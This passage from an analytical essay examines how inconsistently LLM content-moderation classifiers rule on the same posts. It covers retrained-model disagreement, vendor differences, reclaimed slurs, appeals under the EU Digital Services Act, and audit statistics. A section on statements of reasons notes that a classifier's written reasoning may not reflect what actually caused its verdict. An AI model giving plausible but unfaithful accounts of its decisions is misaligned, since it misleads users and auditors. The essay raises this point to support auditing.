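Vague rules are harder to defend in this way. Nobody chose or published the point at which brush becomes too thick for clearing it to count as gardening. The classifier still has to draw a line somewhere, and the seller can't find out where. The marketplace could send every score between 0.4 and 0.6 to a moderator. That creates new lines at 0.4 and 0.6, but similar listings on either side of them differ only in whether a person looks at them, which is a smaller difference than staying up or coming down.

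### Equally accurate models that disagree

A user's verdict can also depend on which of several equally good models the platform happens to use. Marx and colleagues showed in 2020, using tabular data, that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. Gomez, Machado and colleagues extended this point to content moderation in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (FAccT 2024). The models they tested could disagree with each other even if each was perfectly consistent with itself.

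The researchers took two openly available classifiers that label text as toxic or not and retrained each with different random seeds. Neither classifier reads a policy. They trained the ToxiGen classifier 40 times and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. They trained the other, which learned from the Jigsaw toxicity data, 20 times and kept 18. They ran all the versions they kept on statements from four public datasets of toxic and harmless text.

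| Classifier | Versions | Statements on which any two versions disagreed | Average disagreement between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.4% |
| Jigsaw | 18 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The higher figures are better known, but they grow with the number of versions, as do flip rates that count a change under any paraphrase. ToxiGen had nearly twice as many versions, which probably explains part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9%. The last column is more useful to a platform that installs one model. If the platform had installed another version of the ToxiGen classifier, about one verdict in 12 would have been different.

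The versions disagreed more often on statements that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some that the annotators had labelled unanimously. The rate of disagreement also varied with the group a statement targeted. Among the ToxiGen versions, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements got conflicting labels, compared with 30% of statements insulting women or men. Among the Jigsaw versions, racist statements got conflicting labels more than twice as often as those insulting women or men. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the rates were more equal among the ToxiGen versions because the ToxiGen training data contains about the same number of examples for each group.

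The posts are about these groups, but their authors aren't always members. Wrongly flagging such a post harms its author, while wrongly allowing one harms members of the group. The study shows that verdicts on these posts depend more on chance, but it doesn't show which harm is greater.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

The versions that Gomez and colleagues compared had the same design and training data. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) also examined disagreement between systems, but their seven systems came from different makers: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Google's Perspective API, and four general-purpose models.

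They assembled each hateful sentence from interchangeable parts, starting with "all" or "some", then the name of one of 125 groups, then one of 55 hateful phrases. Most also ended with an incitement to hostility. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and positive and neutral ones brought the total above 1.3 million. Every group appeared with the same hateful phrases, so any difference between two groups in a system's average score came from the group's name. The table gives average hate scores, from 0 to 1, for the six systems with published figures for both groups.

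| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of scores across the seven systems was above 0.2. This doesn't establish how many verdicts differed, because the scores are not on the same scale. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's service flags text scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags text scoring above about 0.40, so a text that scored 0.5 on both would be flagged only by OpenAI's.

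Comparing groups within a system avoids that problem. OpenAI's service gave the lowest score in the table for "woke people" and the second highest for "Christians", so the systems differ in more than general strictness. The gap between the two groups may still be fair, because OpenAI's definition of hate, as quoted in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), lists religion among the protected characteristics but not political views. Under that policy the two groups are not similar cases, and neither are the brush and home-defence listings under the marketplace's rule.

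The same doubt applies to the most striking disagreements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored sentences that praised Black people but referred to them by a slur at 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them at 0.018 to 0.142. Whether a slur in a compliment is a violation depends on the policy, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so the systems may have been enforcing different rules.

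Supplying a written policy doesn't remove all such differences. Majumdar and colleagues gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, Bluesky's full policy and asked them to label posts and cite the rules they had applied. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, on posts that Gemma 4 labeled rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions to it. Two moderators could disagree about the machete in the same way. The cited rules may not have determined the labels, but the user can at least dispute them.

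### Whose posts are at risk

Chance and Chang studied slurs that have been reclaimed by the communities they were once aimed at. Such a word can express solidarity or contempt, depending partly on who writes it. The researchers used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the affected community had labelled each post. They tested four general models and four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

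No system agreed well with the community. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts. For the slur reclaimed by Black communities, kappa was below zero for nearly every system and never higher than 0.04. WildGuard, a guard model built for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use. Chance and Chang argue that, because the systems performed so differently, the platform's choice of vendor affects what happens to a reclaimed post more than any stated policy does.

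Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy to say that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered the probability of "violation" by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang regard this as general leniency rather than better judgment. However, the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the model may have made some distinction.

The community annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the text of a post often doesn't show whether that is true. Identical posts by a member and an outsider could be different cases under a policy that permits reclaimed slurs. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart, however good its judgment.

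Writing style can also carry information about who a user is. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a language model read customers' complaints and decided what compensation to offer. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people got slightly but reliably more generous offers. The same complaint also often got a different amount of money when it was reworded, and most of that variation had nothing to do with the persona behind the style. Putting all the complaints into a standard style narrowed some gaps between groups and reversed others, but it didn't make individual decisions stable.

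The same distinction applies to moderation, although these decisions are about money. A classifier could treat every group equally on average and still give individual users erratic verdicts. It could also give the same verdict every time it sees a given text and still always treat one dialect worse, as some of the filters that Kim and colleagues tested may do.

### Human moderators disagree too

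People also disagree about how to apply content policies, so if inconsistent verdicts wrong users, platforms were wronging them long before language models. How often people disagree depends heavily on the material. Ten trained annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 on *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test sentences written to have obvious answers. Two of Majumdar's colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts with a kappa of 0.813, but they were co-authors of the same study and probably shared an understanding of the policy. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), participants who labelled tweets about refugees reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18 to 0.29.

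A written policy seems to help annotators agree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts from Facebook. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.366 when they went by personal opinion and 0.522 when they applied Facebook's standards.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest record of real moderation decisions, 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven involved a dispute, in which two moderators took opposite actions on the same item. Many of these disputes began with a simple bot. For example, a bot removed a comment containing the joke word "europoor" because it matched a filter for racism, and a person restored it.

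The paper leaves unclear how many disputes were between people. It puts the human-only share at 54%, but also reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures can't both be true of the same cases. Depending on which is right, disputes among humans account for between 1% and 7% of the total. Even 7% probably understates disagreement, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator happens to look at the case.

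For a fair comparison with people, a classifier's jitter should be compared with one person's disagreement with themselves, and disagreement between systems with disagreement between people. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of human disagreement by asking 16 people to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The figures below are for labelling text as offensive or not.

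| Comparison | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same item, twice | 25.6% changed | 0.7% to 6.8% (Weng and colleagues' five safety judges) |
| Two judges, same item | 31.7% disagreed | 6.9% and 8.4% (Gomez and colleagues' retrained classifiers) |

On these texts, people disagreed with each other 31.7% of the time, only about 6 percentage points more than one person disagreed with themselves on another day. Subtracting people's disagreement with themselves is like subtracting jitter to get an excess flip rate.

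The judges and classifiers look much more consistent than the human participants, but they were tested on different material that included many easier items. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose 50 texts that had divided earlier annotators, and their participants were crowdworkers rather than moderators. A direct comparison would require giving the same posts and the same policy twice to both moderators and a policy-reading classifier, which none of these studies did.

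Human disagreement does weaken premise 2. An operator can't owe its users perfect consistency if no available moderator, human or machine, can provide it. A fairer duty is to avoid the inconsistency it could prevent with reasonable effort. On borderline posts, a classifier may already be more consistent than a team of moderators. But human disagreement about those posts doesn't excuse a classifier's inconsistency on clear ones. *HateCheck*'s annotators almost never disagreed about obvious cases, while Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy flipped verdicts on clear cases about as often as on borderline ones.

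### Is a random error fair?

Random errors aren't fair just because everyone runs the same risk, either. People accept lotteries for places at a popular school, but a school holds one because it has fewer places than applicants with equally good claims. The marketplace has no such shortage. It could allow all the machete listings like this one or ban them all, so it doesn't have to treat some sellers worse than others. It also told its users that a rule would decide.

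Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the lack of a reason is enough to make a verdict wrong. Gomez and colleagues compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin. They argue from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that the randomness violates a user's rights even if the outcome is legally correct. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrariness is not a moral concern unless special circumstances apply.

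For a single borderline listing on one site, Creel and Hellman's view is more convincing. The seller has lost something that the rule didn't clearly protect and can try another marketplace. The coin-flipping judge is a better comparison when the listing is clearly allowed, but then the seller can already complain that the verdict is wrong.

Creel and Hellman's special circumstance is that many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, so one arbitrary decision can exclude a person from all of them. Suppose five marketplaces each have a 60% chance of removing the machete listing. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that all five remove it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If all five run the same deterministic classifier with the same policy, a single accident of wording or rounding decides all five verdicts, and the chance is 60%. The average number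 of removals is three in both cases.

This could happen because anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and copy OpenAI's published policies. It also limits how much consistency we should demand. Sellers on one marketplace have a claim to equal treatment under its rule, but some disagreement between marketplaces protects sellers, because a listing that one classifier rejects by accident might be accepted elsewhere.

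The defence also fails if the risk is unequal, as the evidence suggests it is. In O'Herlihy and Català's Reddit data, unstable verdicts clustered in cases where the rules were ambiguous. Someone who sells garden tools will meet such cases far more often than someone who sells curtains. If each tool has a 5% chance of an arbitrary removal, independent of the others, a dealer who lists 50 has a 92% chance of losing at least one. Differences between groups are more serious, because people can stop selling machetes more easily than they can change their dialect or community.

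## What inconsistent verdicts mean for appeals

On large platforms, a dealer who loses a listing to an arbitrary verdict can appeal. Whether the appeal helps depends on what went wrong the first time and on who or what reviews the decision.

### One listing, from verdict to appeal

Suppose the marketplace uses its original weapons rule and runs its classifier once on "Selling my father's machete, great for clearing brush". The classifier returns "violation", and software removes the listing. Inconsistency may already have affected the outcome, because the verdict might have been different on another run, with the exception at the front of the rule, or with a slightly different description of the same machete.

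The marketplace then sends the seller a notice: "Your listing breaks our rule on weapons. Clearing brush is land clearance, not gardening." On another run, the classifier might have counted clearing brush as gardening.

The seller replies that the brush is at the bottom of a garden. If the marketplace adds this reply to the prompt, the classifier's input changes, so a new verdict might reflect the new fact or only the extra words.

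The policy may also have changed before anyone reads the complaint. Palla and colleagues warn that operators have trouble tracking changes to a policy prompt, which makes their systems hard to audit. Unless the reviewer has the exact prompt used for the removal, they can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the marketplace has since changed its rule.

### Why a rerun makes a poor appeal

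The cheapest appeal is to run the same classifier on the same post again and restore the post if the new verdict is "no violation". If the classifier flags the post with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n reruns lets it through is

1 − pⁿ.

For a post with p = 0.7 and three reruns, this is 1 − 0.343, or 66%.

| Chance of a flag on each run (p) | Restored after one rerun | Within three reruns | Within ten reruns |
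|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is the worst failure. If the classifier wrongly flags a set of bread knives on every run, the seller cannot win an appeal, even with an excellent case.

Higher up the table, the outcome depends more on how many times a seller appeals than on whether the listing breaks the policy. Suppose the classifier correctly flags a combat dagger on 90% of runs. Ten appeals would still restore it 65% of the time. A professional dealer could automate those appeals or keep reposting the listing, while someone selling one old machete would probably give up after the first refusal.

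Reruns also favour whoever asks for them. A seller asks for one only after a removal, so it can't leave the seller worse off. If the person who reported the listing can also ask for a rerun, a restored listing may be removed again, and the outcome depends on who stops asking first. Deterministic inference would stop these reversals, but every such appeal would then fail because a rerun would always return the original verdict.

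A rerun is more useful for identifying unstable cases. If the verdict changes, the marketplace can send the case to a person instead of restoring the listing automatically.

### Four possible reviewers

An appeal is most likely to correct an error if the reviewer isn't prone to the same one. The entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, since nobody appears to have compared the four reviewers on the same appeals.

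| Reviewer | Unlucky run | Error caused by the policy's wording | Error learned in training | Missing fact or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier again | Sometimes corrects it | No | No | No |
| Different model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if the models don't share it | No |
| Same classifier, reworded policy | Sometimes | Often | Rarely | No |
| Person | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes, if allowed to ask questions and interpret the rule |

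A different model offers a real second opinion, but models often share errors. Alloula and colleagues found that most judges tend not to follow unusual policies, so if one model keeps flagging blades in the section for licensed knife dealers, another may well do the same. The second model might also be more lenient. Because sellers appeal only removals, it would then reverse many of them, including correct ones.

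Rewording the policy would not correct most wrong verdicts, because few verdicts depend on its phrasing. But it can help identify the removals that do depend on phrasing. When someone complains about a removal, the marketplace could rerun the classifier with several equivalent wordings of the policy and show the results to the person deciding the appeal.

A human moderator can notice that the rule doesn't mention brush, ask where the brush is, and settle the question. But moderators are inconsistent too, so letting a seller keep appealing to new ones would give much the same advantage as letting the seller keep asking for reruns. The marketplace can prevent this by recording the first moderator's decision and applying it to later appeals unless the seller provides new facts. It could also have moderators read the post and the rule before the classifier's reasoning, because that reasoning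 may sound convincing whichever verdict it supports.

Even a good decision on one appeal can make the marketplace less fair overall. If the marketplace removes 100 identical listings and five sellers appeal and win, the other 95 listings stay down only because their sellers didn't appeal. The marketplace would do better to define "gardening" after the first successful appeal and run the classifier again on all 100 listings.

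### What EU law requires

In the European Union, a large platform can't leave complaints to a classifier alone. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates each step from notice to appeal.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, restricts their payments or suspends their account. The statement must include:

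- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances that the service relied on
- any use of automated means in taking the decision
- the rule or law that the content breaks, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision.

It must also be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. The duty applies to small services too, but not to deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes.

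Articles 20 and 21 exempt micro and small enterprises. Other online platforms must give users at least six months to complain for free, and must handle complaints in a "non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". People who reported content as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means.

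A marketplace that reran its classifier and sent the seller the result would therefore break the law, though its staff could use a rerun as evidence. The Act doesn't specify how closely staff must look. Someone who approved hundreds of the classifier's answers an hour might formally count as supervising them, but if those answers would change on another run, the decisions would be hard to call non-arbitrary.

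Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform, although both sides must engage in good faith. The platform may refuse to take part if a dispute over the same content and grounds has already been resolved, which limits repeated attempts. Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend handling complaints from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones. A seller could still keep complaining about the machete decision, because a complaint about a borderline case isn't manifestly unfounded.

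The Act has no equivalent of Article 20(6) for first decisions, but data-protection law may restrict fully automating them. In draft guidelines from 2025, the European Data Protection Board said that removing content or suspending an account may count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) reports that the Board adopted the final guidelines on September 17, 2026. Their wording may differ from the draft's.

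The complaint rules appear unchanged as of early December 2026. The EU's legal database, EUR-Lex (2026), lists the Act as in force, with a March correction that doesn't concern the English version. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, as dealing with data, privacy and cybersecurity. On December 4 the European Commission asked for evidence on how the Act is working, including its rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes. It aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

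In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. On November 30, 2026, it made a set of Meta's commitments binding, and the company has four months to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Without a text box, the machete seller couldn't mention the garden, and even a human reviewer would have only the original listing to judge.

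### Can written reasoning serve as the statement of reasons?

A classifier that reasons produces text that resembles a statement of reasons, but OpenAI advises against showing users the raw text. Its model card for gpt-oss-safeguard says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the underlying models, warns that raw reasoning may contain harmful content or reveal rules from the model's instructions.

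The second reason is weaker for a platform that already has to publish its rules. Article 14 of the Act requires services to explain their restrictions and their use of algorithmic decision-making in clear language. A prompt may still contain details that would help people evade the rules, such as a list of code words for weapons.

OpenAI's guide suggests that operators ask the classifier for a separate rationale of one or two sentences for their own records, with the numbers of the rules it applied. A marketplace could adapt this rationale for its notice by adding the redress options and a line about automation. But OpenAI also promises that operators will learn from the model why it made its decision, which is more than the evidence on faithfulness supports.

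Whether that matters depends on what a statement of reasons is for. It could be a justification, such as "Clearing brush is not gardening", which gives a rule and facts that support the verdict and that anyone can check against the policy and the post. Or it could be a causal report, which identifies what made the classifier return that label. An example is "The classifier returned 'violation' because the listing contained the word 'machete'", which would take experiments to check.

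There is a good case that a justification is enough. The Act ties the level of detail to the user's ability to challenge the decision, and a seller who is told that clearing brush isn't gardening knows what to dispute. What caused the verdict also doesn't affect whether the removal was right. A listing for a combat dagger breaks the weapons rule even if the classifier flagged it because of the phrase "never used". Human moderators give justifications too, and platforms don't normally investigate whether a moderator's stated reason was the actual one.

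One objection is that the Act's phrase "facts and circumstances relied on" sounds closer to a causal report, so a notice that mentions brush would be inaccurate if the classifier had reacted to the word "father". A more serious objection is that a justification can conceal discrimination. If a classifier flags borderline posts more often when they are in a particular dialect, every notice can include a plausible rule, and no single notice will reveal the pattern.

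A justification seems sufficient for an individual notice as long as the operator would apply the same reason to every post with the same facts. An inconsistent classifier doesn't meet this condition. If it lets through 40% of identical machete listings, the marketplace isn't treating "clearing brush is not gardening" as a rule, and the notice misleads the seller even though its reasoning is easy to check. Detecting discrimination requires causal evidence from many decisions, which an auditor can collect but a seller can't.

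### How often appeals succeed

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users appeal. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed internally since the Digital Services Act began to apply. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. This higher figure includes partial reversals and covers only platforms that disclosed outcomes, so it doesn't show that moderation got worse. TikTok, Meta and Google dominate Maynard's total.

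Independent bodies disagree with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social media services from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre's staff check whether each decision was consistent with the platform's own policies.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
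| Content removed as restricted goods or services | 100 | 65% |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content left up despite reports of restricted goods or services | 19 | 0% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

These figures leave out 7,378 disputes, 72% of all decisions, in which the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. With those included, users won 88% of the time, but that rate reflects platforms' cooperation more than their moderation. Missing information also affects a figure from User Rights, a Berlin settlement body that found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it decided 66% of cases on the basis of missing information. Among cases that got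 a substantive legal review, it found against the platform in 72.1%. Some of the researchers work for User Rights, and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software.

Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform restores the post. In User Rights cases, TikTok ended up handling the content as the body recommended close to 90% of the time, and Meta about 13%. Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding decisions still expose recurring problems and push platforms to reconsider. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which has had trouble finding out whether platforms implement its decisions.

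These reversals don't prove that a classifier was inconsistent. The first verdict may have been an error the classifier would repeat every time, which a person then corrected. The user may have supplied a new fact, or the reviewer may have read an ambiguous rule differently. The figures also don't separate decisions by language models from those by people or older filters.

People who appeal aren't a random sample of users whose posts were removed. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly treated users appeal but only 4% of the others do, the platform will receive 25,000 justified appeals and 38,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse about 40% of the appealed removals, eight times the error rate among all removals.

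The results for restricted goods, the category closest to the machete, may indicate a consistent bias toward removal. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. Random flips would tend to produce mistakes in both directions, while an overly strict rule or classifier would produce mostly wrongful removals. But there were only 119 disputes, and users chose which ones to bring.

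A platform could find out how many of its reversals involve unstable verdicts by rerunning each reversed case several times with the original prompt and settings. If the classifier returns the original verdict every time, the error was stable. If its verdicts vary, the user may have lost the first time by chance.

### Sending unstable cases to people first

Sellers appeal after they have lost the listing, and out-of-court review is slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. In one of its cases, a Czech photographer filed a dispute in December 2025 after Facebook removed a photo that complied with its rules on nudity. Facebook restored the photo in March 2026.

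The marketplace could instead check whether a verdict is stable before acting on it. Disagreement between repeated runs is a better sign of instability than the classifier's stated confidence, which can stay high even when the verdict reverses.

OpenAI's guide recommends manual review for ambiguous cases but doesn't estimate how much work that takes. In an invented example, the classifier flags 2,000 listings a day. It would flag each of 1,600 stable listings on 99% of runs and each of the 400 unstable ones on 60%. The marketplace reruns the classifier on each flagged listing and sends the listing to a moderator if any verdict differs. Each review takes three minutes.

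| Method | Extra classifier runs a day | Listings sent to a moderator | Moderator time a day | Unstable listings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 hours | 400 |
| One extra run each | 2,000 | 176 | 9 hours | 240 |
| Four extra runs each | 8,000 | 411 | 21 hours | 52 |
| A person reviews every flag | 0 | 2,000 | 100 hours | 0 |

Running the classifier four more times on each flagged listing would catch 87% of the unstable ones, with about a fifth of the moderator time needed to review everything. The marketplace would pay for five runs per listing instead of one, and sellers would have to wait for a moderator. During that wait, the marketplace could keep a listing up if the possible harm is small, as with a garden tool, and hide it if the possible harm is serious.

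This method checks only flagged listings. A weapons advertisement that the classifier would flag on 60% of runs has a 40% chance of being approved on the first run, and nobody looks at it again unless somebody reports it. Rerunning the classifier on approved listings too would check for wrongful approvals as well as wrongful flags, but most marketplaces approve far more listings than they flag, so the number of extra runs would rise sharply.

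Repeated runs also can't detect an error that the classifier makes every time. The bread knives in the earlier example would get five identical verdicts and never reach a moderator, so their seller would still need a person to hear the appeal.

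## Auditing a classifier for consistency

An appeal covers one verdict, and only after somebody complains. To learn how often verdicts change for no good reason, the marketplace's staff or an outside auditor has to test a sample.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose the marketplace runs its classifier once, under one wording of the policy, and reports that it labels 90% of 1,000 test posts correctly. A second run could get the same score with different verdicts on individual posts, because new errors can offset corrected ones. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show whether the machete listing would get the same verdict tomorrow.

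An accuracy score also combines false alarms and missed violations. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B was right on 82.7% of items and gpt-4.1-mini on 84.7%. But Gemma flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. These rates imply that the two models disagreed on at least about 19% of the items. Hu published every verdict, so anyone can count the exact number, which few benchmarks allow.

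### Records that make a verdict checkable

An auditor who reruns the classifier on the machete post may get a different verdict because of jitter, or because the marketplace has since edited its policy or the provider has updated the model. When Weng and colleagues later repeated their test under the same model names, Gemini 3 Flash's jitter had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%.

If the provider has withdrawn the model, another model is a poor substitute. When Weng and colleagues gave their four smaller judges the same records and policy, the judges agreed with each other on only 63% to 88% of verdicts, depending on the pair.

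The marketplace should keep six things for each verdict.

| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Policy | The exact text in the prompt, with the instructions and template around it |
| Content | The post as the classifier received it, and any other posts in the same prompt |
| Model version | The model file or the provider's dated snapshot, the serving software and the date |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, reasoning effort, length limit and output format |
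| Raw output | Everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and any failed attempts |
| Parsing rule | The code that extracted the verdict, the threshold, and what happens when no verdict is readable |

The policy takes up little space if the marketplace stores each version once and links every verdict to the version used. The last two rows are easy to neglect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats them as part of a judge's reliability, and checks whether the output was readable, what the software did if it wasn't, and what the intermediate verdicts were. An operator may also not get the settings it requests. Weng and colleagues found that the service for Gemini 3 Flash accepted a setting for JSON output and then returned prose without warning.

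Even with complete records, an auditor can't always reproduce a verdict exactly, but can run the recorded prompt 20 times. If 12 runs return "violation", the original removal was close to a coin toss. If all 20 return "no violation", either the original verdict was a rare result or something has changed that the records don't show.

### An audit in five steps

The auditor starts with a random sample of real posts. Adding extra borderline cases is useful if the auditor reports them separately or weights them to match their true share of posts.

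1. Run every post at least three times with nothing changed, to measure jitter. Count unreadable verdicts separately, since dropping them makes a classifier look steadier than it is. Weng and colleagues recommend six runs if the aim is to find out which individual posts are unstable.
2. Run the posts under several certified rewrites of the policy. Three people should compare each rewrite with the original on Weng and colleagues' six dimensions, and rate those before giving an overall opinion, so that a general impression doesn't colour the ratings. Running each rewrite twice lets the auditor subtract the jitter of both wordings.
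3. Reword the posts and leave the policy alone. Someone who knows the policy should confirm that each paraphrase keeps every fact that matters under it. Report a flip rate per paraphrase, not the share of posts with at least one flip.
4. Change the policy's meaning so that known answers reverse. If the new rule bans "all blades, including tools", the machete must become a violation. The auditor reports how many of the required changes the classifier made, and how many verdicts changed that should have stayed the same.
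5. Edit the fact that the written reasoning calls decisive and, for comparison, a fact it doesn't mention. Each version needs about 20 runs.

The fourth step catches a classifier that passed the second step by ignoring the policy. The auditor should also interleave the different kinds of run. If the auditor tests the original policy on Monday and the rewrites on Friday, any change caused by a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of wording.

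Auditing 500 posts takes 7,500 runs if each post gets three plain runs, two runs with each of three policy rewrites, two runs of each of two paraphrases of the post, and one run with each of two altered policies. Testing the reasoning on 50 of the posts, with three versions of each, adds 3,000. The human work may be harder to arrange, since checking 1,000 paraphrases at a minute each takes about 17 hours. Weng and colleagues' software checks policy rewrites automatically, but only for length, whether the text has changed and whether the words for the verdicts are still there, so it would accept a rewrite that had lost the exception for gardening tools.

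### How many posts an audit needs

If an auditor tests n independent posts and finds a flip rate of p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a flip rate of 5%, the square root is 0.0154 with 200 posts and 0.0049 with 2,000.

| Posts | Flips | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | ±3.0 points | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| 2,000 | 100 | ±1.0 point | 4.0% to 6.0% |

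With 200 posts, the auditor can't tell a classifier that flips one verdict in 50 from one that flips one in 13. The formula is also slightly inaccurate with so few flips. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from 2.7% to 9.0%.

An excess flip rate is harder to estimate precisely because the jitter is also an estimate. Replacing words with synonyms flipped 5.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts on 200 records, and the formula gives that rate a margin of 3.2 points. For the excess, Weng and colleagues published an interval of −3.2% to 4.6%, a margin of 3.9 points.

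To plan an audit, they calculate how many records it takes to detect an excess of δ when the jitter is j:

n ≥ (1.96σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)² / δ²,

where σ₀² = j(1 − j) and σ₁² = (j + δ)(1 − j − δ). The constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With jitter of 5%, an excess of 5 points takes 185 records and an excess of 3 points takes 477. By the same formula, an excess of 1 point would take about 3,900. These are best treated as minimums, because the formula assumes that the auditor already knows the jitter.

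### Why reruns are not extra posts

An auditor with only 200 posts can't get the equivalent of 2,000 by comparing the two wordings ten times on each post. Ten comparisons on the machete listing improve the estimate for that listing, but they don't show how the classifier treats bread knives.

Suppose 10% of posts flip in half of all comparisons and the rest never flip, so the average flip rate is 5%. With n posts and m comparisons on each, the variance of the estimated rate is

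B / n + W / (nm),

where B is the variance of the flip rate between posts (here 0.0225) and W is the average variance within a post (0.025). For 200 posts and ten comparisons this comes to 0.000125, which gives a margin of 2.2 points. The 2,000 comparisons are worth about 380 separate posts. Even with unlimited reruns, the margin would stay at 2.1 points, because the auditor would still have only 200 posts. Statistical software that treats all 2,000 comparisons as independent will report a margin of 1.0 point, which is far too confident.

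Weng and colleagues avoid this mistake with a bootstrap that resamples whole records, keeping all the results for each record together. It draws 10,000 random sets of records with replacement, so a record can appear more than once in a set or not at all. The spread of the 10,000 estimates gives the interval. An auditor should likewise keep near-identical listings from one seller together when resampling.

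An audit samples wordings as well as posts. Testing one rewrite on 2,000 posts measures that rewrite's effect precisely, but another may have a different effect. Weng and colleagues had a model generate new rewrites for every record, so their averages cover many wordings.

### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues (May 2026) combine their results for each judge into a single Policy Invariance Score, or PIS, between 0 and 1:

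PIS = max(0, 1 − S × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U]).

- E is the excess flip rate under certified rewrites, with negative values counted as zero.
- D is the share of flips that go from unsafe to safe when a lenient policy replaces a strict one.
- U is the share of all flips that are "unreasonable", meaning that they occur on clear cases under certified rewrites.
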